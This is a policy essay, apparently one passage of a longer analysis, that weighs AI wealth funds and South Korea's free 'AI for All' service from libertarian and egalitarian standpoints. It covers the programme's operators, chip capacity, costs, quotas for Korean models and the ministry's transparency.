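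Supporters of the AI wealth fund often cite the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. Cameron, who opposes the fund, replies that technology companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. For a libertarian, the important difference is ownership. Alaska's fund receives part of the state's income from oil under state-owned land, whereas no government owned OpenAI's models. Left-libertarians could support a fund that collected rent on natural resources, but most of an AI company's value comes from other sources.

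Libertarians do not object in principle to a gift that is truly voluntary. Stockholders who are outvoted on Anthropic's plan may complain, but they bought shares in a company whose rules let a majority decide. OpenAI's offer is harder to judge because, according to Gooya News, the company hoped it would ease political pressure in Washington. If officials had threatened to punish a company unless it handed over shares, the transfer would be closer to extortion than a gift.

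The company might also expect something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it from rivals. If it does so and a subscription rises from $20 to $25 a month, the neighbour would pay $60 more a year and receive $5 from the fund. A libertarian should object to that bargain, even though the government and the company both agreed to it, because it restricts what other people may sell the neighbour.

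Egalitarians have a different complaint about voluntary schemes. Furendal discusses the Windfall Clause, a proposal that companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, and he expects it to remain an empty promise. Anthropic's pledge is more definite, but no member of the public could sue if the fund gave its money to somebody else.

### How the three forms compare

| | AI credit | Cash | Shares |
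|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | AI only, unless people may resell it | Anything on sale | Anything the dividends will buy |
| Security | Still provides AI if prices rise, but may not pay the rent | Lasts as long as the legislature keeps paying | Harder for the legislature to cancel, but may lose value |
| Dependence on a supplier | High if one company provides it | Low if people can switch | Low for AI use, high for income if the shares are all in one company |
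| Power over AI | Little | A customer's power to go elsewhere | Some, if the shares carry votes and many owners act together |

Shares in AI companies may pay most when people most need the money, an advantage that the table leaves out. If AI replaces the neighbour's job and many others, income tax will bring in less just as more people need help, while the profits of AI companies may rise. If AI disappoints, the dividends will be small, but the neighbour will probably still have his job.

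This insurance could fail if competition pushes the price of AI down to what it costs to run. The neighbour might then lose his job to a cheap model whose maker earns almost nothing, and the gains would go to the businesses that use it and to their customers. OpenAI's plan to invest in a broad range of firms is better in this respect than a stake in OpenAI alone.

A credit that works with any supplier would also be much safer than a slice of one company's model, because the neighbour could spend it with another supplier if the company raised its prices or began to serve his language badly.

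Cash is usually best for an adult who can buy what he needs, because he knows more about his own life than the government does. But cash will not help him if no model works in his language or no company serves his region. In those cases, somebody has to provide the service. Owning a few shares would not give him a right to use the model either. If the company closed his account, he would still receive his dividend but could not use the model.

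## South Korea's free AI service tested by both positions

South Korea is about to give everyone in the country free, unlimited access to two AI services. On 13 July 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT invited companies to build them on mostly Korean models. One is a general chatbot, and the other is an agent that finds public services and applies for them on the user's behalf. Stan (2026) reported in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* that the programme would run through 2030. In September, Sang Kim (2026) wrote in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that no other country had attempted anything close.

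The government calls the programme AI for All or AI for Everyone in English. The government hopes to narrow the digital divide and rely less on foreign services, which their owners can withdraw or make more expensive, according to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026) on its website.

### Three operators and 512 chips

Six groups applied. On 28 August the ministry chose three consortia, led by the phone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, according to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. The ministry is supplying them with 512 Nvidia B200 chips for 2026. The top-ranked group gets 256 and the others 128 each, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*.

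Kakao's service will run inside KakaoTalk, while KT's will work on television and help with shopping and finding a home (김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). SK Telecom's users will be able to call or text a number without installing anything, which should help older people. The company also wants its service to issue 83 kinds of official certificate. 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*, expect mainly chatbots this year and specialised agents from 2027.

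At least half of the models in each service must be Korean models that their makers trained independently, and at least 30% of use must go to Korean models from companies other than the operator. Operators may use foreign models only for functions that Korean ones handle poorly, such as difficult reasoning, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

On 2 December the ministry confirmed that all three services would launch on 15 December (The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026)). The day before, President Lee Jae-myung told the cabinet that making them free was not desirable. The government still planned a free launch while it considered vouchers and payments for users' data, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026).

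### Kim Yong-beom's fishing rod

The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, made the philosophical case for the programme in a Facebook post on 21 July. "Access to AI should now be regarded as a basic right," Kim wrote (quoted in Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). Kim argued that AI increasingly determines people's opportunities, so the state has a responsibility to leave nobody without it.

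Kim also argued that a guaranteed minimum of computing differs from cash welfare. "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce," he wrote, comparing the policy to giving everyone a fishing rod.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because whether a grant helps someone produce depends on how they use it. A seamstress can use cash to buy a sewing machine, and people can use free computing to choose a jacket, which KT's partners will help them do. The user of a free chatbot also depends on an operator to keep it running, unlike the owner of a fishing rod. Lee doesn't seem to see computing as a replacement for cash. In June he said the country needed something like a basic income to return part of AI's excess profits to the public (한 (2026), in *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요*).

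Kim's better argument is that nobody will move first if the government leaves AI entirely to the market, so the state should carry the early risk and withdraw once companies can manage alone. *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장* (최, 2026) reports that he describes the state as organising the market without producing or controlling AI itself. His argument might justify a temporary subsidy if Korean companies could not otherwise find enough users to make their services worth improving.

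If a pensioner in Busan has a basic right to AI, the state cannot simply withdraw in 2031. It would have to step in again if the operators closed their free services, or if they served everyone except her. A government that only wants to start a market can leave once the market works, even if some people still have no access.

It is also unclear whether the pensioner has a legal claim now, since the operators' agreements are with the ministry, not with her. A charge would not by itself disprove that she has a right, because people with a right to water still pay water bills. But less than five months after Kim's post, the president proposed charging for the service without suggesting that anyone's rights might prevent it. For now, "basic right" describes the government's aim better than it describes anything she could enforce.

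### An equal share of the chips

The unlimited AI promised to everyone would have to run on a limited number of chips. In a July *Korea Times* article, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, Nam (2026) estimated in four steps how many people 256 chips could serve.

1. One B200 can write about 10,000 tokens a second when running Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. So 256 chips can write 2.56 million a second, or about 221 billion a day.
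2. People don't spread their questions evenly. If peak demand is six times the average, and the chips can just handle the peak, they write only a sixth of their maximum over the day, or about 36.9 billion tokens.
3. Someone who asks four questions a day and gets a 500-token answer to each uses 2,000 tokens.
4. Dividing 36.9 billion by 2,000 gives about 18.4 million daily users.

The government has promised the service to everyone, so 18.4 million is less generous than it may look beside the roughly 23 million Koreans who already use generative AI. On the same assumptions, all 512 chips could generate about 73.7 billion tokens a day. Divided among 52 million people, that is about 1,400 tokens each, or not quite three answers.

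The table repeats the calculation for 10 million users, and for the roughly 2,100 chips that the government expects to rent in 2027.

| Chips | People sharing them | Tokens per person per day | Answers per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 52 million | 1,400 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 10 million | 7,400 | 15 |
| 2,100 | 52 million | 5,800 | 12 |
| 2,100 | 10 million | 30,000 | 60 |

Three short answers a day may be enough for someone who wants to understand a letter from the tax office, but they are far too few for an agent that does long tasks. A task that used a million tokens would take up one person's equal share of the 512 chips for about 700 days. With 2,100 chips, it would still take almost six months.

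These results depend heavily on the assumptions, probably most of all on the choice of model. SK Telecom will mainly use A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as Llama 3.3. If that made each chip generate only a tenth as many tokens, an equal share would be one answer every three or four days. The share would shrink less if the model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

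Chips that can handle a peak of six times the average demand are mostly idle at other times. If agents worked at night, when few people are asking questions, one person's share could cover the million-token task in about 118 days instead of 700. Much of that million might also be text that the agent reads, which takes less computing than text it writes. But Nam's figures leave out the computing needed for reading, which grows as a conversation gets longer.

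The ministry seems to expect much heavier use than Nam assumed. It told reporters that about 2,000 chips would serve around 10 million users a year, according to mt.co.kr's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026). By Nam's method, 2,100 chips could serve about 150 million users a day. If the ministry's ratio is right, the 512 chips would serve only about 2.5 million people. Kakao alone hopes for 5 million monthly users by the end of December, according to *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026).

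The operators must estimate demand themselves and invest in enough capacity to meet it, in addition to the 512 chips the state had provided by launch. People may therefore receive much more than an equal share of those chips.

The rule sets no usage limit on essential functions. This differs from equal shares, which nobody has proposed, when demand exceeds what the chips can handle. Suppose an engineer who used to pay for AI moves his work to the free service and runs one million-token task a day. He uses as many tokens as 500 people who ask four short questions each. Unless the operator adds chips or slows him down, some of those people will have to wait. A generous daily limit might therefore protect a pensioner who asks a few short questions better than a promise of unlimited use.

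### Taxpayers, operators and paying customers

The government plans to spend 250 billion won a year on the programme from 2027 to 2030, including 170 billion to rent chips and 30 billion to help the three consortia run and improve their services. That is about 4,800 won a year for each resident. If 10 million people use the service, it is 25,000 won a year per user, or about 2,100 won a month, less than a tenth of the price of a $20 monthly subscription.

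The operators pay for the capacity they add. They must also keep essential functions free after the public computing runs out, however many people use the service. They can recover some of the cost by running advertisements and selling premium features or specialised services.

The operators are the easiest case for a libertarian, because they took on the duty to serve people free when they applied for public support on that condition. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform company, considered applying but did not. It was reportedly worried about the tight schedule and having to use other companies' models. Since Naver could refuse, the others presumably could too. If the free service loses money, SK Telecom will have made a bad bargain, but nobody will have violated its rights.

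This holds only for the duties the operators accepted. A ministry official said access would stay free even as the services became more sophisticated. Suppose an operator agreed to provide a free chatbot, and in 2028 the ministry also declared the operator's best financial agent "essential". The operator would have no complaint if the agreement allowed this, but otherwise the ministry would be taking something the operator never offered.

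Premium customers raise no problem either, because they can keep their money or spend it on a foreign service. Users may also provide data in exchange for the service. Operators can use people's records to improve their services if they get consent or remove identifying details. A libertarian would want to know whether removing those details lets operators use the records without asking.

Taxpayers have no such choice. A fisherman who never uses a computer must contribute, and for someone who agrees with Nozick that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, taking a small sum is a smaller wrong but still a wrong. Naver has a further complaint, because it already offers free AI on its own platforms and its taxes will now help three competitors do the same.

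Lee's national security argument might persuade some libertarians, since believers in a minimal state usually accept taxes for defence. He said that South Korea was building public AI to protect its security and prevent leaks of national data, citing a breach that involved Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," he told the cabinet, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). But the security case is much stronger for secure models for the army and the ministries than for a chatbot that helps people find flats.

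### President Lee's case for charging

Lee opposed making the service free because he thinks people treat free things as worthless, so they should pay something even if they get it back. He also thinks companies that receive a fixed subsidy have no reason to work hard, and suggested giving people coupons that the companies would compete for. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, expects the government to consider refunds in local currency, credit that people can spend in their own area.

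The argument about subsidies is the better of the two. If every adult had a monthly coupon worth 2,000 won, an operator that neglected its service would lose money whenever a user left. Coupons would be better if people could also spend them with Naver or a foreign company, although the government would then give up much of its support for Korean models. Recipients would have more choice under this system, though taxpayers would be no freer.

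Charging people and then refunding them would do less good, because even a temporary fee is most likely to put off the people the programme is supposed to reach. A confident user will pay and claim the refund, but the pensioner in Busan may not have a bank card that works online, and may not know whether AI is worth the trouble.

Lee also wants to give frequent users larger benefits, because their records can help train the models. If the benefit were 10 won a question, an office worker who asks 50 questions a day would get 500 won, and the pensioner who asks one would get 10. That is fair as payment for data, since the office worker supplies more of it, but as a way of sharing AI's benefits it gives the most to people who already use AI a lot.

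### Enough, the worst-off, and the gap

Egalitarians can ask whether the programme gives people enough, whether it helps those who have least, and whether it narrows the gap between its users and people who pay for the strongest models. It could do the first two without narrowing the gap.

South Korea's free AI service has a good chance of giving people enough access for simple tasks. A telephone line that explains a letter, finds a benefit and fills in the application would be valuable to someone who can't use an app, and would need little computing power. SK Telecom's design also partly addresses Sen's objection that the same resource does less for some people than for others.

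However, people have enough AI only if they can rely on it. An opposition lawmaker gave the example of a chatbot that tells someone the wrong way to claim the basic pension. Several companies and models may have contributed to the answer, so the user might not know whom to hold responsible. According to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진⋯이용내역 공개하는 쪽으로*, the ministry promised to discuss terms of service that would make the companies investigate such complaints and deal with compensation. It is also considering ways to let users see the records they need to prove what happened. Without these protections, people who rely on the free advice could end up worse off than if they had queued at the pension office.

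Whether the programme helps those with least depends on who uses it. About 29 million Koreans do not use generative AI. If the service attracted 10 million people who already use ChatGPT or a similar product, it would save some of them the price of a subscription but add no new AI users. An official said at the July briefing that user numbers might ultimately decide which services had succeeded, and that the ministry might replace operators that had very few users. This gives the companies a reason to recruit the people who are easiest to sign up, such as a 30-year-old who has KakaoTalk open all day, rather than a 75-year-old who has never used a chatbot.

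The difference principle also requires a comparison with other uses of the money. The same 250 billion won, divided among the poorest tenth of the population, would give each person about 48,000 won a year. Many of them might prefer the cash. The programme could still be better for them if it helped them claim benefits worth more than 48,000 won, or if the government got the computing much more cheaply than they could. Nobody can tell which option is better for them until the service has run for a while.

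Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the free service's technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services. If so, a person who now has no AI service would gain a great deal. But reports of his remark do not explain what the percentage measures, and a small difference in quality can matter a lot when people compete.

People who buy foreign models can also use the free service, and the operators will sell premium features. The programme may therefore raise the minimum level of access without narrowing the gap between the least and the best access. Someone who only wants everybody to have enough can accept this. An egalitarian who worries about unequal access to AI in lawsuits and exams would also want limits on how people use it against one another.

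### The preference for Korean models

The quotas for Korean models are meant to protect the country's independence. Kim Yong-beom argued that a nation which leaves its AI entirely to foreigners is helpless if they cut off supply, raise prices or change their policies. Someone who relies on a free foreign chatbot is especially exposed, because she cannot afford to pay when the free version ends.

If Korean models are worse, though, the harm will fall mostly on people who depend on the free service. Suppose a foreign model answers 95 in 100 questions about welfare benefits correctly and the Korean one answers 90. Only people with a foreign subscription can avoid the extra mistakes. An egalitarian should object to free users bearing the harm of a policy meant to protect everybody, unless they also receive most of its benefits.

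The figures could easily be reversed. A Korean model may know more about Korean pension rules and understand an elderly caller's dialect better than a foreign one, even if it is worse at mathematics. The quotas probably do the least harm in public services and the most in difficult general work, where the rules already allow some foreign models. If tests showed that a foreign model also gave safer pension advice, the ministry would have good reason to extend the exception.

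Independence will be incomplete because the 512 chips come from an American company. KT's and Kakao's consortia include the Korean chip makers Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which may reduce this dependence over time. A libertarian will not object to the quotas on the operators' behalf, since the operators accepted them when they applied. But taxpayers are funding an industry as well as a service, and they should know how much goes to each.

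### What the ministry should publish

At the applicants' request, the ministry withheld their scores and rankings, and it planned to hold its first inspection of the test versions behind closed doors (김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*). Companies may have good reasons to protect their business plans, but neither libertarians nor egalitarians can judge the programme by how many people sign up.

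Libertarians need to see the agreements, including how they define an essential function, who may change that definition, and whether an operator can leave. They also need a full account of the public cost. The budget figures in the press account for 200 billion of the 250 billion won a year and don't include the value of the chips that the government supplied in 2026. The ministry should state whether its support will end in 2030 and whether operators may train models on anyone's records without consent.

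Egalitarians need to know who the users are. The ministry could publish their ages and incomes, how many have a disability, and how many had never used AI before, as long as it collects the data through voluntary surveys. It should also report how much computing the heaviest users take and how long everyone else waits at busy times. "Half Korean models" needs a definition too, because an operator could offer five Korean and five foreign models but send nearly all the difficult questions to the foreign ones.

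Libertarians and egalitarians both need evidence of the service's quality. The ministry could begin by publishing the questions, models and scores behind the minister's 90% figure. The comparison should include the free versions of foreign chatbots, which many of the programme's users would otherwise use. The ministry should also test the telephone service separately, with callers in their seventies asking about their pensions.
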